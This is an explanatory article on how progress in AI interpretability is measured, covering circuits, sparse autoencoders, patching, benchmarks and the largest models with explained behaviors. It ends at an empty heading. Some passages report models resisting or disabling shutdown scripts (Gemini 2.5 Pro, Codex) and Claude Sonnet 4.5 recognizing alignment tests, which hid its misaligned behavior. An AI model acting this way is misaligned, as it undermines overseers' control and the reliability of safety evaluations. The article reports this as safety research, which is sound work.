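# Benchmarks and yardsticks for measuring progress in AI interpretability

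## How models are interpreted and what a measure of progress needs

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained model. It is needed because developers write a training procedure that sets millions or billions of numerical weights, but nobody writes down the rules that the finished model follows. Mechanistic interpretability, a part of this field, tries to recover those rules by examining the numbers a model computes as it turns an input into an output.

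Progress in interpretability is hard to measure, partly because the field has no agreed scale. In most of machine learning, a new method has to show gains on established tests, but interpretability "lacks clear signals of success", as Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. Researchers have proposed many such signals. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests with a fixed scoring rule for comparing methods. Others are yardsticks, a looser term for any quantity that somebody tracks over time as a sign of progress. Judging either requires some knowledge of what researchers look at inside a model.

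### One sentence, followed through a model

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced a task called indirect object identification to study GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI. The model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". Even quite small language models can do this. Researchers still use the task. The right answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a model reads and writes), so success is easy to score, and the sentence template lets an experimenter swap names, places and objects in a controlled way. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives both reasons for choosing the task.

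The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to that vector. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at a single position. Every part adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so the vector at any layer equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier parts. A researcher can therefore ask how much each part contributed. An *activation* is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and token. The activations of interest here are those at the last word, "to". At the first layer, the vector there holds little more than the word itself and its position. By the final layer it has to favor "Mary" as the next word, so information about Mary must have moved there in between.

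The simplest thing to inspect in an activation is a *neuron*, one number in the list. (Some authors use the word only for numbers to which the network applies a nonlinear function one at a time, while others use it for any entry in any activation.) A neuron that rose only when a name occurred twice would have a meaning that is easy to state. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed that neurons with such clear meanings seem rare in large language models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things at once.

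Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions or units in a model's activations that they take to represent a concept, such as "the repeated name is John". In the best-known example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The exact definition of a feature is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues treated a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admitted that this is slightly circular. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also requires that changing the feature changes the model's behavior, and cites evidence that some concepts do not lie along a single direction.

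One proposed explanation for why a model doesn't give each feature its own neuron is *superposition*, the storage of more features than the activation has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. In one of the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, five features shared two dimensions, with their directions forming a pentagon. Sharing dimensions causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbors, so superposition works only when features are sparse, that is, rarely active together. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with mixed meanings can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

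A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few active units drawn from a large dictionary. Researchers call each unit a latent, and they write L0 for the average number active at once. If *x* is the activation, *x̂* the rebuilt copy and *h* the list of latent values, the standard training procedure minimizes

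‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where the squared error penalizes a poor copy, the sum of the latent values penalizes using many latents, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. Nothing in this formula mentions concepts. A person, or another language model, still has to read the texts that activate a latent and guess what it stands for.

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say produces a given behavior. It describes how the model computes its representations, while features describe what those representations are. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". In their account, some attention heads detect that "John" has already appeared, others use that signal to steer attention away from that name, and a last group copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

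Researchers test such a claim by intervening in the model. In *activation patching*, as described in *PatchLens* (2026), a tool for non-experts, the experimenter runs the model on one sentence and saves its activations, runs it on a slightly different sentence, and then runs the second sentence again with one activation replaced by the saved one. If the answer shifts towards that of the first sentence, the patched location carried information that distinguishes the two. Which sentences are paired determines what the experiment can find. These variants adapt a list in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) to the sentence about the apple.

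| Changed sentence | Expected answer | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| "When Alice and John went…, John gave…" | Alice | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| "When John and Mary went…, Mary gave…" | John | Which name is the answer, with its place in the sentence unchanged |
| "When Mary and John went…, Mary gave…" | John | The answer's identity and its place together |
| "When Mary and John went…, Alice gave…" | No single right name | Whether any name occurs twice |

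The direction in which activations are copied can also change the result. Copying them from the intact sentence into a changed one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying them from the changed sentence into the intact one tests whether the answer depends on them. GPT-2 small has backup heads that copy the name only when an experimenter has disabled the usual ones, so disabling a usual head can make it look less important than it is.

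A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to predict a labeled property from activations. A researcher might train one on the activation at "to" to predict whether the repeated name came first or second. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. *Steering* is an intervention in which the researcher adds a direction to the activations, such as one associated with "Mary", and checks whether the output changes. A change shows that the direction has an effect, though the model may also represent the same concept elsewhere.

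### Three things a number can describe

A score of 0.9 on the Mary-and-John task might measure how good a method is, how well people understand one model, or how useful an explanation is in practice. In *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) grade methods. They have each circuit-finding procedure produce circuits of many sizes, then give the procedure one overall grade. Wang and colleagues assessed understanding of one model by asking whether their circuit performs the task as well as the full model does, contains every component the model uses, and is free of irrelevant ones. Their answers apply to one behavior in GPT-2 small, and a technique that did well there could fail on another model. An explanation is useful in practice if it helps somebody repair an error or decide against a deployment. Orgad and colleagues call this actionability,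 and they grade it by how precisely research specifies an action and how well evidence supports that action's value.

Success on one count does not guarantee success on the others. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers can identify a mechanism, confirm it causally and still be unable to control the behavior reliably. Conversely, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) note in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that features no human can interpret might still be useful for changing what a model does, so they test control separately from interpretability. Even an excellent circuit-finding method leaves nearly everything else about a model unexplained if it is applied only to sentences about shops and apples.

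Researchers disagree about how much weight practical use should carry. Orgad and colleagues want it as a core standard, and their best argument is that a finding that works in an application is less likely to be an artifact of the analysis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds a harder test of whether mechanistic explanations can achieve engineering goals better than black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. But a finding's usefulness can take years to appear. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues described MLPs as a kind of key-value memory. Orgad and colleagues classify that paper as work that recommended no specific action, and it would have scored near zero for usefulness at the time, yet later research on editing facts in models built on it. Measures of understanding, by contrast, can improve for years without benefiting anyone outside the field.

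### Five requirements

The first thermometer makers had to judge their instruments without a more direct way to check the temperature. Makelov and colleagues describe the same problem for SAEs, which are trained to find a language model's true features even though nobody knows what those features are.

A yardstick needs *validity*, which means that it tracks the thing that matters. Early open-tube thermometers fell short because they responded to air pressure as well as temperature. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary and only one latent active at a time could in theory rebuild every activation perfectly, using a separate latent for each, and reveal nothing. Rebuilding accuracy is a proxy metric, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one people care about. *On Challenges in Evaluation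 Methodology* (2026) includes in its checklist the question of what evidence connects a better score on a proxy to practical usefulness.

*Reliability* means that repeating the measurement gives the same score. A thermometer that shows 36, 39 and 37 degrees within a minute is unreliable, even if its average is right. In interpretability, repeating a measurement can mean drawing new example texts, rewording the prompts or retraining an SAE from another random starting point. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that automated scores for feature explanations are sensitive to such choices, including which texts the scorer draws. Barez and colleagues suggest checking sensitivity to settings by dividing the gap between the highest and lowest scores across reasonable settings by the average score. If scores range from 0.6 to 0.9 with an average of 0.75, the result is 0.4, and a rival's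 lead of 0.05 means very little. Fixing the random seed lets others reproduce a score, but they have to try other seeds to find out whether it was a fluke.

A perfectly steady instrument may still lack *discrimination*, the ability to separate better from worse. A thermometer marked only every ten degrees, for example, is too coarse to distinguish a fever from good health. In the Mary-and-John task, discrimination depends on the choice of score. Accuracy changes only when the model's answer flips. Wang and colleagues instead used the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for "Mary" and for "John". For GPT-2 small the gap averaged 3.56, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". If disabling one head cut the gap to 2.56, "Mary" would still be about 13 times as likely, so accuracy would not change even though the head had clearly contributed to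 the model's preference for "Mary".

A measure of progress needs a known floor and ceiling, just as the Celsius scale needs the freezing and boiling points of water. For a circuit, the floor is usually the model with all its components disabled, and the top reference is usually the full model. Researchers can disable a component by setting it to zero or to its average value, among other ways, and the floor changes with the method. A circuit can also outscore the full model. GPT-2 small contains heads that make the right name less likely, so a circuit without them can favor "Mary" more strongly than the full model does and score above 1. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the best attainable score in a realistic network is hard to know in advance. One remedy, which they also use, is to train a model around a known circuit. This supplies a ground truth, a correct answer that the test's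 makers built in, but the model studied is then one made for the purpose.

The last requirement is *comparability over time*. Even when a test stays the same, its results can shift because of changes around it, and in interpretability the models, the prompts and what researchers already know all change. MIB fixes the pairing of each sentence with its altered version, because a different alteration would measure something else. It also holds back a private test set with names and objects that do not appear in the public one. Publication can also spoil a test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5, an OpenAI model, describes the circuit for this task and lists the "canonical heads" from published work. GPT-5 wrongly credits that work to Anthropic; it was done by Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research and Berkeley. An automated researcher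 that gives such an answer may have discovered the circuit or remembered it, and the score alone is not enough to determine which. Keeping a test unchanged allows comparison with older results but gives researchers and models more time to become familiar with it. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues compromised by combining two heavily studied tasks with two that had barely been studied.

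## Why interpretability long lacked comparable numbers

Researchers have long complained that interpretability lacks comparable numbers. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, found little agreement on what interpretability is or how to benchmark it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found no consensus on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results. When Mueller and colleagues launched MIB in 2025, researchers were still introducing new methods with their own ad hoc comparisons. The most direct of several plausible reasons is that researchers built their papers as separate case studies, though the other reasons help explain why they did so for so long.

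### Early proposals for a common test

Doshi-Velez and Kim saw researchers evaluating interpretability in two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared that a type of model, such as a short list of rules, was interpretable, and then looked for the best model of that type. Both approaches relied on a sense that "you'll know it when you see it".

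Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the field to base its evaluations on experiments with people. In the most demanding kind, experts do their real job with the help of an explanation, as when doctors diagnose patients. A cheaper kind gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation of it. Formal proxies such as sparsity need no human subjects, but Doshi-Velez and Kim thought them most appropriate after human experiments had validated them. They also imagined a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method and a measured result in every cell. The table would have provided a common scale, but they acknowledged that it would be expensive because each cell needs an experiment in a real application.

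Later efforts were narrower. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published sanity checks for saliency maps, which are pictures that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model. Olah and Jermyn (2024) explain in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that such maps need checking because some get their rich structure mainly from the original image. A sanity check can expose a bad method, but it doesn't rank the methods that pass. Stephen Casper and colleagues built benchmarks and competitions around trojans, hidden behaviors that the organizers plant in a model for others to find. Tracr compiles known programs into transformers, the type of network GPT-2 is, so researchers know the right explanation from the start. FIND, a benchmark that Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues released in 2023, compares methods only within one class, according to Mueller and colleagues.

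None of these became a common scale, because each tests a different skill. A tool that finds trojans may be unable to recover a program. Success on a planted or compiled mechanism also doesn't show how well a method handles mechanisms learned in ordinary training.

### No answer key

Interpretability researchers have better access to their subject than most scientists do. They can read every weight in a model, change any activation and repeat an experiment exactly. But they have no correct description of the model to check their own against.

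*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a model that translates English into Spanish. Suppose every doctor in its training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and one neuron determines whether the translation uses the masculine "el". The neuron might detect doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from profession, or it might detect men. Both explanations fit the training data perfectly, but testing the neuron on a sentence about a man who is not a doctor would distinguish them.

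As the example suggests, a missing answer key makes measurement harder but not impossible. Rival explanations predict different results on new inputs or after an edit to the model, and researchers can count how many predictions come true. Olah and colleagues tested predictions this way on InceptionV1, an image classifier in which some neurons seemed to detect curves. When they gradually rotated an image that activated one of these neurons, that neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation started. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their account of how the detectors work, and the result behaved much like the originals. Researchers could have used an agreed list of such predictions to produce comparable numbers years before anyone had an answer key.

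Without known correct answers to check against, researchers turned to convenient substitutes. When Karvonen and colleagues announced SAEBench in 2024, they wrote that the field had optimized sparsity because it lacked labels for a model's true features. But compiled models, for which the correct answers are known, didn't produce a common scale either.

### Separate case studies and no common unit

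Researchers studying circuits typically pick one behavior in one model, then choose how to score their explanation. Even scores with the same name may measure different things. Mueller and colleagues found that researchers use "faithfulness" for two goals. Some want the components that help the model do the task, while others want every component that affects the task, including those that hurt. When GPT-2 small must predict a name, for example, some attention heads make the correct name less likely. Leaving them out improves the circuit by the first standard and worsens it by the second. Some studies select components for one goal but score them by the other.

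The findings are also hard to pool. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) complain that tables, circuit diagrams and feature lists stay in the notebooks of the studies that produced them. They put statistics about the parts of three networks into standard records that users can query in plain language. For a small image classifier, 96.8% of the top five results were relevant, against 20.4% for a more conventional search of the same statistics. This makes findings easier to retrieve but not easier to compare. The strength of a unit's link to a concept is a correlation in one network and a measure of class selectivity in another, and the GPT-2 records hold features of attention patterns.

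Researchers gain little by applying a stricter test to fix this. Leo Gao points out in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that nobody wants to publish a circuit that looks no more impressive than earlier ones, even if it has passed a harder test.

Interpretability also lacks a common unit. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes, or stored examples. Circuits are hard to compare for the same reason. Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compares the original Mary-and-John circuit with recent circuits from his own team. The original has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, while the recent ones need only about six channels and neurons. The behaviors are only roughly similar in complexity, though, and the smaller circuits come from models that OpenAI trained from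 scratch to be easier to interpret. Gao concedes that this makes the comparison harder, but he expects that researchers can extend the technique to existing models.

Researchers can often compare measurements in different units by adopting a convention. For example, Mueller and colleagues count a component as all of its outgoing connections, so that circuits made of components and circuits made of connections can be compared by size. The choice is debatable, but it did not require agreement on what a feature is.

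The timing of the first broad benchmarks suggests how much each of these causes mattered. SAEBench and MIB appeared while researchers still had no answer key for ordinary models and disagreed about features. The two benchmarks differed from earlier work by running many methods on the same tasks and scoring them with the same formulas.

### Models that change or stay closed

Olah and colleagues worried in 2020 that each network might need to be understood from scratch. They had seen curve detectors in several image classifiers, including AlexNet and VGG19, but called this evidence anecdotal. If features did not recur across models, they wrote, researchers would have to focus on a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

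The models kept changing as attention moved from image classifiers to language models. Older models can't always be used in new tests because they may be unable to do the tasks. On the public test questions for MIB, GPT-2 small completes 92% of the Mary-and-John sentences correctly but gets 0% of the additions and 3% of the easier grade-school science questions, so it has no successful addition mechanism to explain. A series of measurements on GPT-2 small is therefore limited to simple behaviors, and switching to larger models partway through means that later results describe a different model from earlier ones.

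Closed models add another obstacle because outside researchers cannot examine their internals. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind studied Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a shutdown script after being told that it would be shut down before it finished a set of math problems. The team read the reasoning the model wrote before acting and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the team made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Palisade, another research group, then found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. Without access to those models' internals, Nanda's team could only guess why.

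These obstacles explain why a series of measurements breaks off over time and why outsiders can't extend one to many of the strongest systems. Papers on the same open model were hard to compare for a different reason. The weights of GPT-2 small have been public and unchanged since 2019, but researchers who studied it chose their own tasks and metrics.

### Disagreement over the aim

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, sets out how Nanda's team sees the field's purpose. The team has given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. It now starts from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then picks a proxy task, a measurable job on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal.

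The team's experience with SAEs was one reason for the change. For much of 2024, it had judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell how small the error needed to be or what reducing it would make possible. It learned far more by testing SAEs on practical tasks, and they did poorly on several.

In Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind's team acknowledges that the direction might itself carry concepts related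 to misalignment, and so cause the behavior it seemed to reveal, but considers this unlikely here.

Gao still wants to understand networks fully. He argues that behavior alone may not show whether a model is secretly pursuing its own aims, and that a safety method that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning on a future model. He also thinks progress toward full understanding can be measured. One test he favors replaces a model's activations with values simulated from written explanations of its features, then checks whether the model still performs as well. Another disturbs everything outside a proposed circuit in ways that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right.

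The strictest tests of this kind give every existing technique a score of zero, so researchers use weaker tests and try to make them stricter. The recent OpenAI circuits, for example, still work when the rest of the network is fixed at its average over general training text, which is a harder test than using an average over the task's own sentences. Gao considers this progress, and it probably is, but scores from each stricter test can't be compared with earlier ones.

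One reader replied to Gao's post that no human could hold all the detail in a model. People could perhaps give well-supported answers to specific questions instead, but the reader doubted that this would differ from the pragmatic approach. Backup heads like those in GPT-2 small make even such answers harder to give.

The two sides agree on a good deal, since Google DeepMind's team calls reverse-engineering one bet among several and Gao wants regular empirical feedback. They disagree about which results should count. A steering direction derived from two prompts can be a success by the pragmatic standard while explaining almost nothing by Gao's. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends judging ambitious work by how much it helps on tasks too, which would apply the pragmatic standard to both kinds of work.

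*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post written in response, objects that this standard selects for the wrong work. Interpretability methods require the extra work of examining a model's internals, yet they have to compete with black-box methods that don't. The standard keeps only the methods that beat the black-box ones, whether or not they improve anyone's understanding. The pragmatic team's partial answer is that a proxy task can test understanding directly, by checking whether an explanation predicts the effect of a change, as the team's shutdown study did. But that study also supports the critic's objection, because reading the model's written reasoning was enough, without examining its internals.

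This disagreement predates the 2025 posts. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already distinguished usefulness in an application from formal proxies, and Olah and colleagues described some researchers who wanted a benchmark and others who wanted user studies. The disagreement makes a single agreed number unlikely, but researchers could still have reported several numbers, so it can't be the main reason that comparable ones were missing.

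### Can early benchmarks mislead?

Some researchers think the field was right not to rush into numerical measurement. Olah and Jermyn argue that young sciences usually begin with qualitative discoveries, as when biologists had to discover cells before they could count white blood cells. A single number is useful for deciding between a few well-defined hypotheses, but in a new field people often don't yet know which hypotheses to consider. For example, a physicist in the 1800s who listed explanations for the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear physics.

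They are particularly critical of papers that define a metric, claim that it tracks some property and then measure it with great care. Error bars don't help if the metric tracks the wrong thing. One example from their own work is tanh regularization, a change to how SAE-like dictionaries are trained. It looked promising in summary statistics, and the researchers realized these were misleading only when they later inspected the features.

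The best reply is that researchers can fool themselves without numbers too, as Olah and Jermyn acknowledge. They guard against this by looking for structure too complex to be noise or an artifact of the instrument, like the cells Robert Hooke drew. Nanda's team doubts that most researchers can rely on such judgment. It recommends limiting open-ended exploration to a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then testing the insight on a task. It concedes that this might sacrifice rare breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much weight to give that risk. Lindsey's team explores freely and finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not for guiding the research.

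The history of SAEs gives both sides some support. A Google DeepMind team used reconstruction error, an early metric, to guide much of a year's work, and later called its reliance on that metric a significant tactical error. But the team changed course because of other measurements, taken on practical tasks. The episode is a good argument against trusting an unvalidated proxy, which was also Doshi-Velez and Kim's position in 2017, but a weaker argument for waiting to measure anything.

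### Grading methods by scientific standards

Even without a benchmark, experiments can hold research to account by testing its claims. In 2020, Olah and colleagues suggested treating a network as an object of natural science, about which researchers make claims that an experiment could refute. The same year, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos called for firmer scientific practice in the field. Among other things, they criticized the use of visualizations to build intuition without a testable claim.

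Lee and colleagues use this idea to compare four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong, and reproducible if the same mechanism appears across repeated runs and slightly different inputs. An explanation meets the third standard if it can be used to predict what the model will do under new conditions.

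| Family of methods | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights as explanations | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models predict from concepts that human experts have labeled. If such a model gets a concept wrong on a knee X-ray, a doctor can correct it and see whether the prediction improves, which makes the explanation testable. But the labels often don't carry over to another task. SAEs aren't reproducible because the features they find depend on the training text. In one case Lee and colleagues cite, a feature for refusing requests that was found with chat-formatted text didn't generalize to ordinary web text.

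No family meets all three standards, and probes, the simplest of the four, do best. The grades are harder to use as a measure of progress because they cover whole families, whose members can differ greatly in quality, and circuits have no row of their own. Lee and colleagues are also arguing a position, and they give no procedure for assigning a "maybe". If SAEs moved up a grade in a later edition, readers could not tell whether the method had improved or the grading had become more lenient.

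## The largest model with an explained behavior

One of the simplest yardsticks for interpretability is the number of parameters, or trained weights, in the largest model for which somebody has explained at least one behavior. If the series starts with the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, the number rose about 600-fold in eight months, to 70 billion.

How much that rise means depends on what counts as an explanation. In the loosest sense, a behavior is explained once researchers have located a part of the model and shown that the behavior depends on it. A stricter sense also requires an algorithm, the steps that the parts carry out. The strictest also requires evidence that the algorithm is right, from interventions whose results match its predictions on most inputs. The largest model with an explained behavior is different under each definition. Because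 the yardstick counts only the largest model, one success on an easy behavior can raise it, while failures on smaller models leave it unchanged.

### GPT-2 small and the repeated name

Wang and colleagues started at the output of GPT-2 small and worked backward. Their main tool was path patching, a variant of activation patching that changes what one attention head passes to a chosen later part of the model. They replaced the head's contribution with the one it makes on a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell sharply, that connection mattered.

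The researchers started with the three heads that copy "Mary" to the output and found that they copy names in general. When a name was passed through the weights of one of these heads, it was among the five most likely output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then studied the four heads that steer attention away from "John". These heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and the position has the larger effect. Together with the heads that detect the repetition, both groups carry out a short algorithm that discards the repeated name and outputs the other.

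The finished circuit has 26 heads. With every other head fixed at its average, it keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference. But the circuit is incomplete because it includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running, and GPT-2 small can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are disabled.

The 87% is also weaker evidence than it seems. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's logit, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46. Yet the simpler circuit was easier to prove incomplete. To test completeness, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the results. Removing random sets of heads affected the 26-head circuit and the model similarly, but a search for bad cases found sets whose removal left their logit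 differences up to 3.09 apart, almost as large as the model's original logit difference of 3.56.

The explained behavior is also narrower than completing the sentence. GPT-2 small ranks "Mary" above "John" 99.3% of the time but gives "Mary" an average probability of only 49%, since many other words could come next. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7% accuracy on its own run of the task. A circuit that explains why the model ranks one name above the other may not explain why it sometimes produces neither.

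Wang and colleagues used the algorithm to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They concede that someone could have found this trick without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the model processes the altered sentences.

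### Price checks in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. They asked it to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, and wrote down four algorithms that would solve the task. One checks whether the amount is above the lower price and whether it is below the upper one. Another measures the amount's distance from the midpoint between the two prices.

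They then looked for places in Alpaca's activations that behaved like the variables in each algorithm. For example, if the amount is $3.50 and the bounds are $1.30 and $8.55, the answer is yes. If part of the activation encodes "above the lower bound", then copying that part from a prompt in which the amount is too low should change the answer to no. The score is the share of swaps after which Alpaca gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Because a variable may be spread over many neurons, a training procedure learns which directions to swap and how many.

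The algorithm with both price checks matched Alpaca after 86% of swaps, and a version that tracked only the lower check matched after 90%. The two rival algorithms reached 70% and 72%. Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly. The directions that the procedure had learned for the price checks also worked for new price limits and for an instruction to answer "True" or "False", so the procedure probably hadn't just memorized its training prompts. This check was needed because the same procedure found spurious matches of up to 69% in an untrained network, which vanished on new prompts.

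This account comes closest to the strictest sense of "explained", but it covers a small behavior. Wu and colleagues only used pairs of prices that differed by $2.50 to $7.50, because Alpaca made too many errors outside that range. Their account also starts from the results of the comparisons and doesn't explain how Alpaca gets from the digits in the prompt to "above the lower price".

### Multiple-choice letters in Chinchilla

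The 70-billion-parameter model is Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how it gets from the text of the right answer to its letter in multiple-choice questions. Smaller versions can't do this. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla scored 26% when it had to give a letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% when scored on the answer text. The largest model scored 68% on letters.

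Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, and each contributes directly to the scores of the four answer letters. Lieberum and colleagues calculated these contributions on 128 questions. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the total contribution favoring the right letter. Copying the activations of all 45 from one question into another recovered most of the model's accuracy on the first question.

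Next they sorted the heads by what they attend to. "Correct letter" heads attend to the label of the right answer and copy it. Other heads always attend to the same letter, so most of them can't identify the right answer on their own. They traced the correct letter heads' inputs back to heads that carry information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt.

The researchers then asked how the correct letter heads recognize the right label. They could compress the signals that the heads match against each other to three dimensions without hurting performance, which suggested a simple rule such as "attend to the third item in the list". Such a rule should work with any labels, but when the researchers replaced A to D with random letters, the compressed signals recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla did poorly and these heads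 seemed to contribute nothing.

The study located the last stage of a circuit and gave an approximate algorithm for part of it. It did not explain how Chinchilla identifies the right answer, which is most of what makes such questions hard, or why it replies with a letter. The study also has no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct contributions mattered much less when the researchers patched them individually.

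The 80% for Chinchilla can't be compared with the 87% for GPT-2 small. The GPT-2 figure measures how well a circuit performs when the other heads carry no information about the names. The Chinchilla figure is a share of the summed direct contributions to the correct letter's score, and the sum leaves out components that lower that score.

### Claude models of undisclosed size

From 2025, the series includes commercial models whose developers don't publish their size. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which the company has applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method approximates the model's MLPs with sparse features, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. For a given prompt, the graph shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.

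The imitation is imperfect, so some of the influence in a graph passes through error terms that have no interpretation. A completeness measure gives the share that passes through features and input tokens. It applies to one prompt, and a high value would not explain why the model attended to one word instead of another. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) write in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that attribution graphs have revealed circuits for a variety of behaviors in production models but don't explain attention either. They also say the method has to work one prompt at a time because connections between features are noisy when researchers estimate them across all prompts. In their view, later work at Anthropic on attention made progress but usually didn't produce simple circuits.

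In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which examines Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in an activation alters the final layer's activations at that token and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. The average is a matrix *J*. Applied to an activation *h*, the lens gives

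softmax(W · norm(*J* *h*))

where W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for words. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Such lists can include concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. While the model counted to five, for example, they contained "halfway" and "done".

Suppressing these representations leaves the model's writing fluent but impairs its more complex internal reasoning, which supports the claim that they matter. However, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers, and most of the model's features lie outside the space it describes. It locates representations that many behaviors use, but its output is a list of words, which doesn't specify the algorithm behind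 any of those behaviors.

| Study | Model and parameters | Behavior | Method | Share accounted for | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Nov. 2022 | GPT-2 small, 117 million | Choosing between two names | Path patching | 87% of the logit difference | MLPs; fails the hardest completeness test |
| Wu and colleagues, May 2023 | Alpaca, 7 billion | Checking a price against two limits | Learned swaps of activations | 86–90% of swaps match the algorithm | How the model makes each comparison |
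| Lieberum and colleagues, July 2023 | Chinchilla, 70 billion | Giving the letter of a known answer | Direct contributions and patching | 80% of positive direct contributions | Finding the answer; unfamiliar labels |
| Ameisen and colleagues and related work, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, undisclosed | Various, one prompt at a time | Attribution graphs | Differs by prompt | Attention patterns |
| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, July 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, undisclosed | Internal reasoning in general | Jacobian lens | Not tied to one behavior | Early layers; concepts longer than one token |

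If locating the part of a model responsible for a behavior counts as explaining it, the latest examples are Claude models, whose sizes are unknown. If an explanation must include an algorithm, the largest model of known size is Chinchilla, though the proposed algorithm is partly wrong. If the algorithm must also pass tests on most inputs, the best candidate is Alpaca, which is a tenth of Chinchilla's size, and it qualifies only if "most inputs" means prompts that follow one template.

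### The smallest model nobody has fully explained

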